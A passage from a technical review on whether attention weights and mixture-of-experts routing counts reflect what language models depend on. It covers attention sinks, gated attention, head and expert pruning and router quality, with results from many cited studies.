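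An attention head might attend to two tokens, A and B, with weights 0.9 and 0.1. If A's transformed vector is (0.1, 0) and B's is (0, 5), A contributes (0.09, 0) to the output and B contributes (0, 0.5). B's contribution is more than five times as long, even though A has nine times the weight. Setting A's contribution to zero therefore barely changes the output, from (0.09, 0.5) to (0, 0.5). Masking A has a much larger effect because it raises B's weight to 1, which moves the output to (0, 5).

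Kobayashi and colleagues found this pattern in BERT, a Google language model from 2018, using 992 pairs of Wikipedia paragraphs. Earlier work had shown that BERT's heads give very large weights to the marker that separates two passages, but that changing those weights hardly affects the model's predictions. The lengths of the vectors explain why. For the separator, weight and vector length had a rank correlation of −0.69, so the largest weights tended to fall on the shortest vectors and the products stayed small. For ordinary words, the correlation was −0.06.

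They also found that BERT plays down common words by giving them shorter vectors, not lower attention weights. Rarer words had longer vectors (a rank correlation of 0.75), but rarity had almost no relation to weight (0.06), so a map of attention weights would not show this effect. In a German-to-English translation system, the lengths of the weighted vectors also matched source words to their translations more accurately than the weights did.

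The length of Aᵢⱼf(xⱼ) is therefore a better usage measure than Aᵢⱼ, and it takes little more computation. But it is still measured in a normal run, and it can overstate what the model would lose if a position were removed. This happens when two long contributions point in opposite directions and cancel, or when a long contribution points in a direction that no later layer responds to.

### Attention sinks

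The first token of a text is the most striking example of a large weight on a short vector. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) reports that almost 80% of the attention in a typical prompt goes to the first token in Llama 3.1 405B, a large open model from Meta. That token is usually a marker that begins every text and has no meaning of its own.

Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023) named such positions "attention sinks" in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*, having found them while trying to save memory. A model generating a long text stores a key and a value vector for each earlier token. The key determines how much weight the token gets, and the weight multiplies the value. An obvious way to save memory is to keep these vectors only for the most recent tokens. Xiao and colleagues tried this with Llama-2-13B on a book of 65,000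 tokens and measured perplexity, which is e raised to the average loss. A perplexity of 5 means that the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among five equally likely tokens.

| What the model could attend to | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| The latest 1,024 tokens | 5158.07 |
| The first four tokens and the latest 1,020 | 5.40 |
| Four line breaks in place of the first four tokens, and the latest 1,020 | 5.60 |

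Losing the first four tokens of a book ruined the model's predictions tens of thousands of tokens later, but replacing them with line breaks did almost no harm. People can therefore misjudge an attention sink in two opposite ways. Someone who takes attention weight as a sign of important content would conclude that the opening tokens contain the most important information in the book, while someone who sees that they are meaningless might delete them to save memory and break the model.

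This happens because of how a head computes its weights. For each pair of positions, it calculates a score sᵢⱼ and then applies the softmax function, Aᵢⱼ = exp(sᵢⱼ) / Σₖ exp(sᵢₖ). This makes the weights add up to 1 even when no token is relevant, so the weight must still go somewhere. Every later position can attend to the first token, so a head can easily learn to put the weight there. Removing this sink takes the largest term out of the denominator, and all the other weights grow, just as token B's weight did when A was masked.

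Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, found that the first token's value vectors in Llama 3 8B are much shorter than those of other tokens. Its keys are also short, but they point in nearly the same direction as later tokens' queries, so the attention scores are high. The content of the text makes little difference. Gu and colleagues counted a head as having a sink if it gave the first token more than 0.3 of its weight on average, and found sinks in 99% of the model's heads on natural text and 91% on random sequences of tokens. When they trained models of up to a billion parameters with a form of attention whose weights need not add up to 1, no sinks appeared.

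A sink also seems to be useful. Attention blends information across positions, and after many layers the vectors at those positions can become too similar to tell apart. Barbero and colleagues argue that sinks slow this down, since a head that puts most of its weight on a near-empty vector adds almost nothing. They describe one head in Gemma 7B that attends sharply to the previous token when it is an apostrophe, and copies a long vector. Otherwise the head attends to the start marker and does very little. They also changed a single word in a prompt, such as "greatest" to "best", and found that the change spread much further through the model when the start marker was missing.

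How much a model depends on one sink token varies with training. Barbero and colleagues trained small models of about 120 million parameters. In one, the start marker always came first during training, and removing it raised the loss from 2.69 to 7.56. Another was trained without a marker fixed in first place. About 65% of its heads had a sink on the first token, but removing the marker raised the loss only from 2.69 to 2.70, because the next token became the sink. Both models attended heavily to the marker when it was present, but only the first depended on it. The larger models that Xiao and colleagues tested also differed. Without the opening tokens, perplexity rose from about 15 to 460 in MPT-7B, but only from about 12 to 18 in Falcon-7B.

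The content of a sink may sometimes matter. *BOS Summary* (2026), a paper on models that process images and text, cites an analysis in which the sink carries structured information about the whole input and influences what the model writes. In the line-break experiment, Llama-2-13B could do without the original content on one book, but perplexity over a whole book may hide tasks where the content is useful.

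### Gates and learned sinks

If sinks arise because a head cannot abstain, letting it abstain should reduce them. One way is to multiply the head's output by a gate, a number between 0 and 1 that the model computes from the current input. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (Rizwan, Salam and Uddin, 2026) reports that when Qiu and colleagues tested this in a 15-billion-parameter model, the average share of attention on the first token fell from 46.7% to 4.8%. When all the heads shared one gate value, it fell only to 30.1%, presumably because the heads need to abstain at different times.

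*The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) likewise reports that gates responding to the model's current state eliminated sinks with little increase in perplexity when each head had its own gate, while gates that ignored the input left the sinks in place. But Rizwan and colleagues could not reproduce the benefit in their own models, which had only about a million parameters, so it may appear only in larger models. This matters in practice because Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model with 2.8 trillion parameters, uses gated attention.

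OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models have a learned sink instead. Each head has one extra score b that takes part in the softmax but belongs to no token. *Heads of Security* (2026) explains that the model then discards the weight on this extra option without rescaling the rest. The weight on token t becomes

exp(sₜ) / (exp(b) + Σₖ exp(sₖ)),

which equals the ordinary attention weight multiplied by g = Σₖ exp(sₖ) / (exp(b) + Σₖ exp(sₖ)). If the scores of the real tokens give a sum of 1 and exp(b) is 9, then g is 0.1 and the head acts at a tenth of its strength, with the ranking of the tokens unchanged. *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* (2026) proves the equivalence in general, so a learned sink is a gate in another form.

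Learned sinks do not always replace existing ones. *MiniMax Sparse Attention* (2026) reports that the first token remained the main sink in several heads after learned sinks were added to the model. The final design does not include learned sinks.

These designs change what attention weights can reveal. In a gated model, a head may put 0.9 of its weight on a word while its gate is at 0.01, so the weights need to be multiplied by the gate before being compared. The gate also shows how strongly the head acts at each position, which ordinary attention does not. This is still a measure of usage, but of the head rather than the tokens. These designs also create new ways to misread a weight of zero. Some layers of gpt-oss can attend only to a window of recent tokens, and *Before Attention Sinks Form* (2026) points out that once the first token leaves that window, the architecture forces its weight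 to zero. That zero is therefore not evidence that the model no longer depends on a sink.

### Attention over layers

Kimi K3 also applies attention across its layers, which is unusual, using a method called Attention Residuals. In an ordinary transformer, each layer receives the unweighted sum of all earlier layers' outputs. Attention Residuals replace this sum with a weighted average, using weights the model learns to choose. To save memory, the Block version groups layers into blocks and averages over the blocks' outputs. The weights show how much each part of the model draws on each earlier stage, which researchers would otherwise have to infer. In *When Does Routing Become Interpretable?*, Javadov (2026) tested whether the weights also show what the model depends on.

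The model had 0.6 billion parameters and 28 layers in eight blocks. Its task was to look up a value in a short list, such as the word that goes with "Alice", and choose it from four options. Javadov divided the sources a layer can draw on into four families. The embedding is each token's vector before any layer has processed it. The current source is the unfinished block containing the layer. The other two are the most recently completed block and all older blocks except the embedding. Javadov masked each family in turn, separately for each layer's attention and feed-forward parts, and measured the average fall in the log-probability of the right answer over 200 prompts.

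| Source | Mass, attention part | Cost of removal | Mass, feed-forward part | Cost of removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | 0.195 | 0.130 | 0.228 | 6.382 |
| Current block | 0.338 | 2.444 | 0.603 | 1.254 |
| Latest completed block | 0.099 | 0.016 | 0.085 | 0.064 |
| Older blocks | 0.368 | 1.885 | 0.083 | −0.193 |

In the feed-forward parts, the current block had more than two and a half times the mass of the embedding, but removing the embedding lowered the log-probability of the right answer five times as much. Removing the embedding lowered it by 6.38, which divides the probability by almost 600, while removing the current block lowered it by 1.25, which divides the probability by 3.5. The latest completed block had a mass of almost 0.1 in both the feed-forward and attention parts, and removing it had almost no effect. The mismatch was milder in the attention parts, where the older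 blocks had slightly more mass than the current block, but removing them lowered the log-probability slightly less.

Averaging over layers explains some of this, because a source can be indispensable at one stage and still get a moderate share overall. Removing the embedding did nearly all of its damage in the first third of the layers, whereas the mass is averaged over all of them.

Javadov's control is an ordinary model of the same size, trained without Attention Residuals and run through the same code with weights supplied by a fixed formula. The formula depends only on the number of available sources, so the weights reflect nothing the model has learned. Yet the current block gets 0.840 of the mass in both parts of the layer, and someone who did not know about the formula might report that the model relies mainly on recent computation.

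That report would name the right source. Removing the current block from the control lowered log-probability by 8.24, while removing any other family lowered it by at most about 0.02. But the current block had identical mass in the feed-forward and attention parts, so the weights would not reveal that removing it lowered log-probability by 8.82 in the former and only 2.64 in the latter. The ranking was right because the formula feeds the layers mostly the current block, not because the model had learned to weight it more heavily.

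The study covers one trained model on one artificial task, and the model chose the right option only 54% of the time, against 25% for guessing. The masses come from the last token of the prompts it got right, while the removal effects come from all 200 prompts, so the two columns do not describe the same set of cases. Masking a source with 0.603 of the mass also multiplies the others by about 2.5, which may cause some of the measured effect. A source whose removal has no effect may still carry information that other sources duplicate. These limitations are unlikely to fully explain a gap as large as the one between the embedding and the current block, but the size of the gap in other models is unknown.

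### How many heads a model can lose

With whole heads, a clear attention pattern makes it tempting to assume that the head matters.

In 2019, Michel and colleagues found that they could remove a large share of the heads from a trained translation model and from BERT without a significant loss in performance. The same year, Voita and colleagues gave every head in a translation model a gate and trained the model further with a penalty for each gate that stayed open. They could close the gates on 38 of the 48 heads in the part that reads the source sentence, which lowered the model's score by 0.15 points on BLEU, a 100-point measure of translation quality.

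Baan and colleagues applied both methods to a model that summarises news articles, and also checked what the heads attend to. One head concentrated on place names, which would seem useful in a news summary, and several attended almost entirely to the next or previous word. The researchers then removed the heads one at a time. No removal changed the quality of the summaries by a statistically significant amount, except that of one head explicitly trained to copy words from the article.

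They could also prune 34 of the 64 heads they considered with almost no loss. The score on ROUGE-1, which counts words shared with a human-written summary, fell from 38.76 to 38.67. This does not mean that heads are useless. The OR gate of the earlier sections would also show zero loss from each single removal, and the pruned model presumably relied on the 30 heads that remained. The model could also adjust during pruning, which ablation does not allow. The place-name head also looks less essential because a second model, trained in the same way from a different random start, reached about the same quality without developing such a head.

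Baan and colleagues tried to make attention heads easier to read by replacing softmax with a function that can give tokens a weight of exactly zero. The patterns became cleaner, and more of the heads mattered when removed individually. But pruning could remove even more heads than before, so the cleaner patterns had not prevented redundancy.

Attention to neighbouring words did predict which heads would survive the pruning. All the heads with this pattern survived, and they made up almost half of the survivors. Their pattern was also by far the sharpest, with some heads giving 80% or more of their largest weights to adjacent words. The place-name and grammar heads spread much of their attention over other tokens.

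### Retrieval heads

The best case for a usage-like score comes from models that search long texts. In *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality* (2024), Wu and colleagues hid a sentence in a long, unrelated document and asked a model to reproduce it. They credited a head each time the token it attended to most was in the hidden sentence and matched the token the model was producing. The head's retrieval score is the share of the sentence's tokens for which this happened.

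Fewer than 5% of heads scored high. When the researchers removed these heads, the models failed to find the sentence and made up answers. Removing other heads at random did not have this effect. The score, which was based only on observing the intact model, predicted the effect of removing heads.

The retrieval score probably predicts ablation damage well because it measures much more than attention. A head scores only when it attends to the exact token in the hidden sentence that the model then outputs, so the score depends partly on the model's output. An attention sink would score zero, however much attention it receives. The ablation also tested the same kind of retrieval that the score was based on. A high score is therefore good evidence that removing a head will damage retrieval, but much weaker evidence that it will damage anything else.

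Some later work identifies retrieval heads without relying on attention scores. *DuoAttention* (2024), a method for saving memory on long texts, measures how much the model's output changes when a head can attend only to the sink tokens and the most recent ones. It uses this measure of dependence partly because attention scores leave out the value vectors.

### Combining direction and size

A score can also include the effect on the output without any ablation. Bouger, Teglia and Loubet Moundi (2026) propose one for a classifier that detects prompt injection, which is text that tries to trick a language model into following an attacker's instructions. Their influence score for head h in layer k is the product

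S = Δ · C · α.

Here Δ measures how far the head's output pushes the decision towards "injection" (if positive) or "benign" (if negative). C is the head's share of what its layer's attention adds to the running total, and α is that layer's share among all layers. A head scores high only if it adds a lot, in an influential layer, in a direction that affects the decision. The score corrects the main fault of raw attention weights, which don't measure the size or direction of what a head adds.

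The researchers checked the score by ablation on 30,000 prompts, about a third of them attacks. Removing the six heads with the highest scores on correctly detected attacks lowered F1 by 0.014, to 0.898, and the classifier missed 257 more attacks. Removing six heads chosen by Δ alone lowered F1 by 0.009, and removing six chosen by C alone lowered it by 0.007. For correctly recognised benign prompts, removing the heads chosen by Δ alone lowered F1 by 0.015, more than the 0.009 drop from removing those chosen by the full score.

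The extra factors helped in one group and hurt in the other, and all the effects were small. Each set of heads was chosen by some measure of contribution, so the results don't show how much ablating six arbitrary heads would have reduced performance. Huang's audit of GPT-2 used that baseline. Bouger and colleagues suspect that self-repair kept the losses small.

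## Routing counts in mixture-of-experts models

Unlike attention heads, experts have a usage count, which is the share of tokens on which an expert runs (u in D = u·e + (1 − u)·a). Engineers have a practical reason to rank experts by this count. A mixture-of-experts model runs only a few experts per token but has to keep all of them in memory, so deleting the least-used ones looks like an easy way to save memory.

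### Load balancing

An unconstrained router tends to send most tokens to a few experts, so the others get too little training to become useful. Uneven use also slows the computation, because developers spread the experts over many processors and the rest have to wait for the busiest one. Developers therefore train the router to use the experts evenly.

He, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Preserving Long-Tailed Expert Information in Mixture-of-Experts Tuning*, describe a common way to do this, which is to add a penalty to the training loss:

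penalty = α Σ fᵢPᵢ, summed over all experts.

Here fᵢ is the number of tokens expert i receives divided by the number it would receive if tokens were spread evenly, Pᵢ is the average probability the router gives it, and α sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty falls when the router moves probability from an expert with f = 2 to one with f = 0.5. Yoon, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Are Experts Misrouted?* that the penalty's gradient depends only on these shares and probabilities. It does not depend on what the experts compute or on whether another choice would have lowered the loss.

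DeepSeek-V3, a large open-weight model, instead adds a bias to each expert's score before the router selects experts. After every training step, the training program lowers the bias for experts that received too many tokens and raises it for those that received too few. The bias affects only the selection, and the routing weights come from the original scores. An expert can therefore run because of its bias and then get very little weight. Suppose three experts have scores of 4, 1.5 and 1 for a token, the model runs two of them, and the third expert has a bias of 1. Its score for selection becomes 2, so it runs in place of the second expert. A softmax over the original scores gives the first expert a weight of 0.88 and the third a weight of 0.04, but a usage log counts one selection for each.

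Load balancing makes usage frequency a weaker signal because it makes the frequency similar for all experts. But the balance is never perfect, and it applies to the mixture of texts used in training. Usage can still be very uneven on one kind of text, as He et al. found in the models they examined.

Experts that receive equal numbers of tokens can still differ greatly in routing weight. Developers often monitor balance with MaxVio, which is how far the highest expert's token count exceeds the average, divided by the average. Li, Jin and colleagues propose applying the same formula to each expert's share of the total routing weight. Suppose a layer has four experts and runs two per token. Experts A and D run together on half of the tokens, and B and C run on the other half. Every expert has the same count, so the ordinary MaxVio is 0. But if A gets 0.9 of the weight whenever it runs with D,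 and B and C split theirs equally, A has 0.45 of all the routing weight and D has 0.05. The weight-based MaxVio is then (0.45 − 0.25)/0.25 = 0.8.

Li and colleagues found two kinds of failure in models with 512 experts per layer and about 50 billion parameters. In later layers, a few experts tended to receive most of the routing weight. In early layers, the router often scored its first and eighth choices almost equally, so the experts it selected were nearly interchangeable with others it did not select. Routing counts in such a layer can look normal even though the selections are nearly arbitrary.

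Tsao, Lin and Wang (2026) argue in *Is MoE Routing a Huffman Code?* that load balancing causes redundancy in Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, which has 256 experts per layer. They recorded which kinds of reasoning step each expert ran on and how far into the solution it ran. The average similarity between two experts' profiles exceeded 0.886 in every layer, on a scale where 1 means identical proportions. This is only limited evidence of duplication, because the profiles describe when experts run rather than what they compute. Any two experts that follow the overall mix of steps will have similar profiles. They also did not train a comparable model without load balancing.

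### Scores for deciding which experts to delete

One-shot pruning scores every expert by running the model on sample text, called calibration data, then deletes the lowest-scoring experts without retraining. *How to Score Experts for One-Shot MoE Expert Pruning* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) puts several competing scores into one formula, starting from the change in a layer's output when an expert is removed. On a token that used the expert, the change is g·E + ρ, where g is the expert's routing weight and E is its output vector. The term ρ covers the effect of rerouting, in which the router brings in the next-ranked expert and rescales the weights.

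Computing ρ requires simulating the removal of every expert separately, so Liu and colleagues leave it out. In four models, the lists of lowest-ranked experts with and without ρ mostly overlapped by around 95% or more, and by roughly 85% in the worst case. Both lists are based on changes to the layer's output, however, and a large change there does not necessarily affect the loss.

Their general score is

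S(b, α, β) = (1/Nᵇ) Σ gᵅ‖E‖ᵝ, summed over the N tokens on which the expert ran.

‖E‖ is the length of the output vector, also called the activation norm. The first setting, b, controls how frequency affects the score. If b = 0, the score is a total, so running more often raises an expert's score. If b = 1, the score is an average over the tokens where the expert ran. The exponents α and β set how much the routing weight and the activation norm count, respectively, and setting either exponent to 0 removes its factor.

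The table applies the formula to two invented experts. Expert A runs on 1,000 tokens, with a routing weight of 0.1 and an output of length 2. Expert B runs on 100 tokens, with a weight of 0.3 and an output of length 10.

| Score | (b, α, β) | What it measures | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency | (0, 0, 0) | Number of tokens | 1,000 | 100 |
| SEER | (0, 1, 0) | Total routing weight | 100 | 30 |
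| EAN | (0, 0, 1) | Total output length | 2,000 | 1,000 |
| RCN | (0, 1, 1) | Total of weight × length | 200 | 300 |
| REAP | (1, 1, 1) | Average of weight × length | 0.2 | 3 |
| MAN | (1, 0, 1) | Average output length | 2 | 10 |

Pruning by the first three scores would delete B, and pruning by the last three would delete A. In the identity's terms, frequency measures only u. RCN resembles u·e, but uses the size of the expert's contribution in place of its effect on the outcome. REAP and MAN leave out u and resemble e. They favor an expert that runs rarely but contributes a lot when it does, even if its total effect over the sample is small.

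How often a model uses each expert depends on the calibration text, so a ranking from one kind of text may be useless for another. Liu and colleagues removed 25% of the experts from Qwen3-30B-A3B, which has 128 per layer, calibrating on either general web text or text that matched the test. The table gives the percentage of problems solved on EvalPlus (programming tests) and MATH-500 (competition math problems).

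| Score | Programming, general text | Programming, matching text | Maths, general text | Maths, matching text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency | 0.0 | 86.2 | 19.6 | 79.4 |
| SEER | 0.3 | 85.1 | 20.2 | 80.6 |
| EAN | 0.1 | 86.4 | 19.4 | 79.2 |
| REAP | 59.9 | 85.2 | 77.8 | 80.6 |
| MAN | 86.8 | 87.1 | 79.2 | 78.8 |
| No pruning | 87.1 | 87.1 | 80.2 | 80.2 |

With general text, frequency pruning removed the model's ability to program, presumably because the experts it needs for code seldom run on ordinary web pages. The same rule lowered scores by less than one percentage point on either test when it used matching text. Frequency pruning with general text also did well on multiple-choice questions, where the average fell only from 73.7% to 73.2%, and on a writing test, where it beat both REAP and MAN.

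The contrast was smaller in other models. With calibration on general text, ERNIE-4.5-21B scored 25.4% on the programming tests after pruning by frequency and 27.7% after pruning by REAP, down from 86.7% before pruning. OLMoE scored zero after pruning by either method. This comparison also has no random baseline, so it cannot show how much better any of these scores is than the result of deleting experts at random.

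### Pruning by frequency and pruning at random

He and colleagues tested whether the most-used experts are enough by keeping only the most-used 75% in each layer of two models and giving the pruned models seven sets of maths problems. With 24 of 32 experts left in each layer, the average score of gpt-oss-20b fell from 77.9% to 64.5%. With 48 of 64 left, that of DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite fell from 79.7% to 69.4%. Almost half of the second model's loss came from GSM8K, a set of multi-step word problems, where its score fell from 82.6% to 49.0%. It lost only 1.1 points on the simpler problems of MultiArith.

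They also kept every expert but ran fewer per token. With two experts per token instead of four, the gpt-oss model scored 70.3%, a smaller drop than when the least-used quarter of its experts was deleted. These results show that the rarely used experts matter as a group, but usage could still be informative, because deleting a random quarter might have done more damage.

In *Not All Experts are Equal*, Lu, Liu and colleagues (2024) found that pruning the least-used experts from Mixtral 8x7B lowered its scores more than pruning experts at random. The model has eight experts per layer and runs two of them for each token. Before pruning, it averaged 67.58 on eight general tests. With six experts left per layer, it averaged 63.04 after random pruning and 60.77 after frequency pruning. With four left, the averages were 56.41 and 55.83. Frequency pruning also did worse than random pruning at both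 sizes in the version of Mixtral trained to follow instructions. A third method tried every possible subset of experts in a layer and kept the one that best reproduced the layer's original output. It scored highest in all four comparisons.

*Reconstruction-Optimized Expert Pruning for Mixture-of-Experts Language Models* (Markovic-Voronov, Prastakos and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison on newer models, with calibration text that matched the task. The table shows some of the results, as percentages of problems solved.

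| Model and task | Experts kept | Random | Frequency | REAP | No pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral, maths | 6 of 8 | 20.15 | 8.96 | 23.55 | 47.61 |
| Mixtral, maths | 4 of 8 | 3.08 | 8.75 | 11.45 | 47.61 |
| GLM-4.5-Air, programming | 96 of 128 | 22.39 | 32.21 | 64.18 | 65.30 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, programming | 96 of 128 | 0.00 | 61.44 | 59.83 | 60.57 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, programming | 64 of 128 | 0.00 | 1.87 | 52.49 | 60.57 |
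| Qwen3-30B-A3B, maths | 64 of 128 | 0.00 | 66.33 | 94.73 | 96.40 |

On Qwen3-30B-A3B, removing a random quarter of the experts left the model unable to solve any programming problem, while removing the least-used quarter did no measurable harm. Usage was therefore a very informative guide to which experts the model could lose. Some of its advantage over random pruning may arise because random pruning can remove super experts, the few experts whose extreme outputs create attention sinks. But choosing experts by usage frequency failed when the researchers removed half of them, while the pruning method REAP still kept most of the model's ability.

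A plausible explanation is that usage identifies experts that a task hardly needs but does not rank the others well. If an expert runs on one token in 10,000, removing it probably does little harm on average because its usage u is so small. Once those experts are gone, the pruner has to choose among experts with moderate counts, where differences in e matter more. In Mixtral, each expert runs on a quarter of the tokens on average, so there may be few nearly idle experts.

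Individual scores also ignore redundancy, so a pruner may keep two experts that supply the same information. Markovic-Voronov and colleagues therefore chose experts jointly, seeking the set that best reproduced each layer's original output. With 48 of 128 experts left, Qwen3-30B-A3B scored up to 50.50% on programming with this method, compared with 38.43% with REAP. They also gave extra weight to tokens that use rarely selected experts, so that frequently selected experts would not dominate the choice. This helped in 16 of 22 comparisons.

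Frequency can still be useful as one factor in a score. *PRIME* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compresses models by deleting some experts and merging others. It multiplies the distance between two experts' average outputs by how often the expert to be merged runs, which has the same form as u·e. With 80 of 128 experts left in Qwen3-30B-A3B, treating all experts as equally frequent lowered the model's GSM8K score from 89.08% to 84.76%, and also lowered its scores on multiple-choice questions and programming. Researchers have improved their results both by favouring rare experts and by favouring frequent ones, but they were correcting different methods.

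In *MoNE*, Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025) observe that some experts' outputs vary a lot although the router does not select them often. They replace each deleted expert with its average output, in effect a permanent mean ablation, so removing an expert with nearly constant output does little harm. Their score multiplies the variation in an expert's output by a factor they call frequency-based, but the formula for that factor divides by the number of tokens the expert received, so it measures average routing weight, not frequency. Replacing a quarter of the experts in Qwen2-57B-A14B this way lowered average accuracy on nine tests by 0.14 points.

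### An audit of individual tokens

Pruning experiments change every layer at once and measure the result on whole tasks. Engmann and colleagues tested the narrower claim that, when several experts run on the same token, removing one with a higher usage statistic does more damage. They examined OLMoE, Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B and DeepSeek-V2-Lite, which run four to eight of their 60 or 64 selectable experts per layer. They tested four statistics in five layers of each model: utilization rate, activation norm, average routing weight when active, and the standard deviation of the activations. This gives 60 combinations of model, layer and statistic.

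For each combination, they sampled 200 token positions and ranked the experts active at each position by the statistic. They removed the top-ranked expert and recorded the change in loss, then restored it and did the same with the bottom-ranked one. If the statistic is informative, removing the top-ranked expert should usually raise the loss more. They expressed the result as Cohen's d, the average difference divided by the standard deviation of the differences.

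The values of d ranged from −0.131 to 0.222. The researchers counted a combination as significant only if a t-test gave p below 0.0025, a threshold that accounts for 20 tests per model, and a Wilcoxon test supported the result. The Wilcoxon test uses ranks, so a few extreme values affect it less. No combination met both conditions. For utilization rate, the plain usage count, the largest d was 0.163, and 10 of the 15 values were positive, about what chance would produce.

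The result is convincing for usage counts but less so for activation norm, the strength of an expert's output. Engmann and colleagues write that the signs were inconsistent across layers for each statistic, as one would expect if there were no effect. Yet 14 of the 15 values for activation norm are positive. If positive and negative signs were equally likely and the results were independent, at least 14 would be positive only about once in 2,000 times. The results may not be fully independent, since they come from the same collection of text, but together they suggest a weak positive relationship. The average d is only about 0.06, so activation norm would be a poor guide for any single token.

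The sample was too small to detect effects of this size. With 200 positions, d has to reach about 0.22 to pass the t-test at the strict threshold. If the true value were 0.15, a test like this would pass only about one time in six. Engmann and colleagues acknowledge that their estimates are imprecise and do not claim that the effects are exactly zero. They argue that a control experiment rules out low statistical power. In it, they ranked the running experts by routing weight on the token in question instead of by an average over many tokens. With this ranking, d was 0.231 in the last layer of OLMoE (p = 0.0013 on the t-test).

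But the control hardly differs from a result the researchers rejected. In the last tested layer of the Qwen model, the standard deviation of the activations passed the t-test (d = 0.222, p = 0.002), but they dismissed it as noise because its Wilcoxon p was 0.036. The control's Wilcoxon p was 0.019, above the 0.01 threshold they set for control experiments. Both results fail if the t-test and the Wilcoxon test must each meet that threshold, and both pass if the Wilcoxon p only has to be below 0.05. Neither standard justifies accepting the control and rejecting the other result, so the control is weak evidence that the method could have found a real effect.

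A more basic limitation is that the audit compares only experts already running on a token, so it measures conditional effect, e, not total dependence, D. Suppose one expert runs on 30% of tokens and another on 1%, and removing either raises the loss by 0.02 on the tokens where it runs. The audit would correctly find no difference between them. If a is negligible, though, the model's average dependence on the first is 30 times as large, 0.006 against 0.0002. When e is unrelated to u, usage counts are a reasonable guide to which experts can be removed with the least average damage. The audit's null result is therefore compatible with the success of frequency pruning on Qwen3-30B-A3B, but it is evidence against the belief that a frequently used expert does more important work each time it runs.

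Engmann and colleagues also measured how many of the eight running experts OLMoE could lose at once. They removed experts in one layer at a time, starting with those that had the highest routing weights, at 500 token positions per layer. The table shows the average increase in loss.

| Layer | One expert removed | Seven experts removed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.009 | 0.028 |
| 1 | 0.018 | 0.068 |
| 7 | 0.009 | 0.020 |
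| 8 | 0.015 | 0.070 |
| 9 | 0.029 | 0.083 |
| 15 (last) | 0.082 | 0.431 |

An increase of 0.083 lowers the probability of the token that came next by about 8%, a small drop given that seven of eight experts were removed. In the last layer, an increase of 0.431 lowers it by about 35%, but few tokens were close to that average. The median increase was below 0.02 in every tested layer, including the last, where the 95th percentile was 2.633. Removing the seven experts from the last layer therefore made almost no difference on most tokens, but divided the probability by about 14 or more on at least one token in 20.

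Each expert also changes the running total of the model's computation most in the last layer. Removing one expert moved that total 41 times as far in OLMoE's last layer as in its first. The distance grew by a similar factor in the Qwen model, where routing weight did not predict the loss in any tested layer. Routing weight did predict how far removing an expert would move the total, with correlations between 0.56 and 0.74. This is partly automatic, because the model multiplies each expert's output by its routing weight. A usage measure can therefore accurately reflect how much an expert adds to the total but be a poor guide to whether the prediction depends on that expert.

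Engmann and colleagues conclude from the small effects in earlier layers that pruning works because of redundancy, which makes most ways of choosing experts interchangeable. The experiments with random pruning contradict this as a general explanation. Removing seven experts at one position in one layer leaves the rest of the model intact and able to compensate. Pruning removes experts at every position and in every layer, so small errors can accumulate. Qwen3-30B-A3B solved no programming problems after random pruning, but as many as before after frequency pruning. It is not one of the three models in the audit, and OLMoE may be more tolerant, but the result shows that redundancy within one layer does not make the choice of experts unimportant.

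### Whether the router chooses well

A usage count records the router's choices, but the router may not have chosen the experts that would have helped most. Yoon and colleagues tested this by forcing models to use other experts while processing their own correct solutions to hard maths problems. At each token, they compared the router's normal choice with 32 random sets of the same size, drawn from the 32 experts with the highest router scores. They rated each set by the probability the model then gave to the next token in the solution.

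A token counted as confident if the average probability under the alternatives was above 0.9, and as fragile if it was 0.5 or less. The results are for the last layer of Qwen3-30B-A3B.

| | Confident | Ambiguous | Fragile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of tokens | 78.7% | 14.3% | 6.9% |
| Router's choice was the best of 33 | 51.9% | 1.5% | 0.8% |
| Probability with the router's choice | 99.6% | 77.9% | 40.2% |
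| Probability with the best choice | 99.8% | 88.9% | 60.6% |

The best alternative set of experts raised the probability of the next token by 20.4 percentage points on fragile tokens. The researchers found gaps between 11.8 and 24.9 points in the last layers of gpt-oss-20b, DeepSeek-V2-Lite and OLMoE. They trace the problem to training, where the model learns only from the loss of the experts that ran and gets no direct information about how an unselected set would have done on the same token. Load balancing can make the router try neglected experts more often, but it does not provide this comparison.

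The gap overstates how badly the router chooses, because the researchers picked the best alternative after seeing the next token. Even if the 33 choices differed only by luck, the best would beat a typical one. The router's choice was the best of the 33 on 0.8% of fragile tokens, below the 3% expected by chance, but it was among the best ten on 36.7%, compared with 30.3% by chance. Yoon and colleagues also note that some of the next tokens may have been lucky guesses, which no router should have predicted.

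A router that improved without access to the next token would be better evidence that some of the original choices were avoidable mistakes. The researchers therefore retrained the last layer's router, without changing the experts, to prefer sets of experts that had given a lower loss. Qwen3-30B-A3B and gpt-oss-20b then solved slightly more problems from two mathematics competitions at most of the attempt limits tested, so at least some of the original mistakes were avoidable. But the gap on fragile tokens did not shrink. It was 19.2 points before the change and 20.5 points afterwards on text written with the new router, so most of it may be impossible to close without access to the next token.

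Usage counts also give a selection on a confident token the same weight as one on a fragile token, where the choice of experts can decide whether the model continues correctly. In the same measurements, nearly four fifths of all selections in the last layer of Qwen3-30B-A3B happen on confident tokens, where the best alternative improves the probability by only 0.2 points.

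## Rarely selected experts that a model cannot do without

In some models, the router's choice of experts for the first token of a text affects every token after it. Su, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models*, traced this effect to a handful of experts with extreme outputs, which they named super experts. Qwen3-30B-A3B has 6,144 experts, 128 in each of 48 layers. Three are super experts. Layers 1, 2 and 3 (counting from 0) have one each, numbered 68, 92 and 82 respectively. When Su and colleagues removed these three, the model repeated itself on nearly every maths problem until it reached its length limit.

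### From three experts to an attention sink

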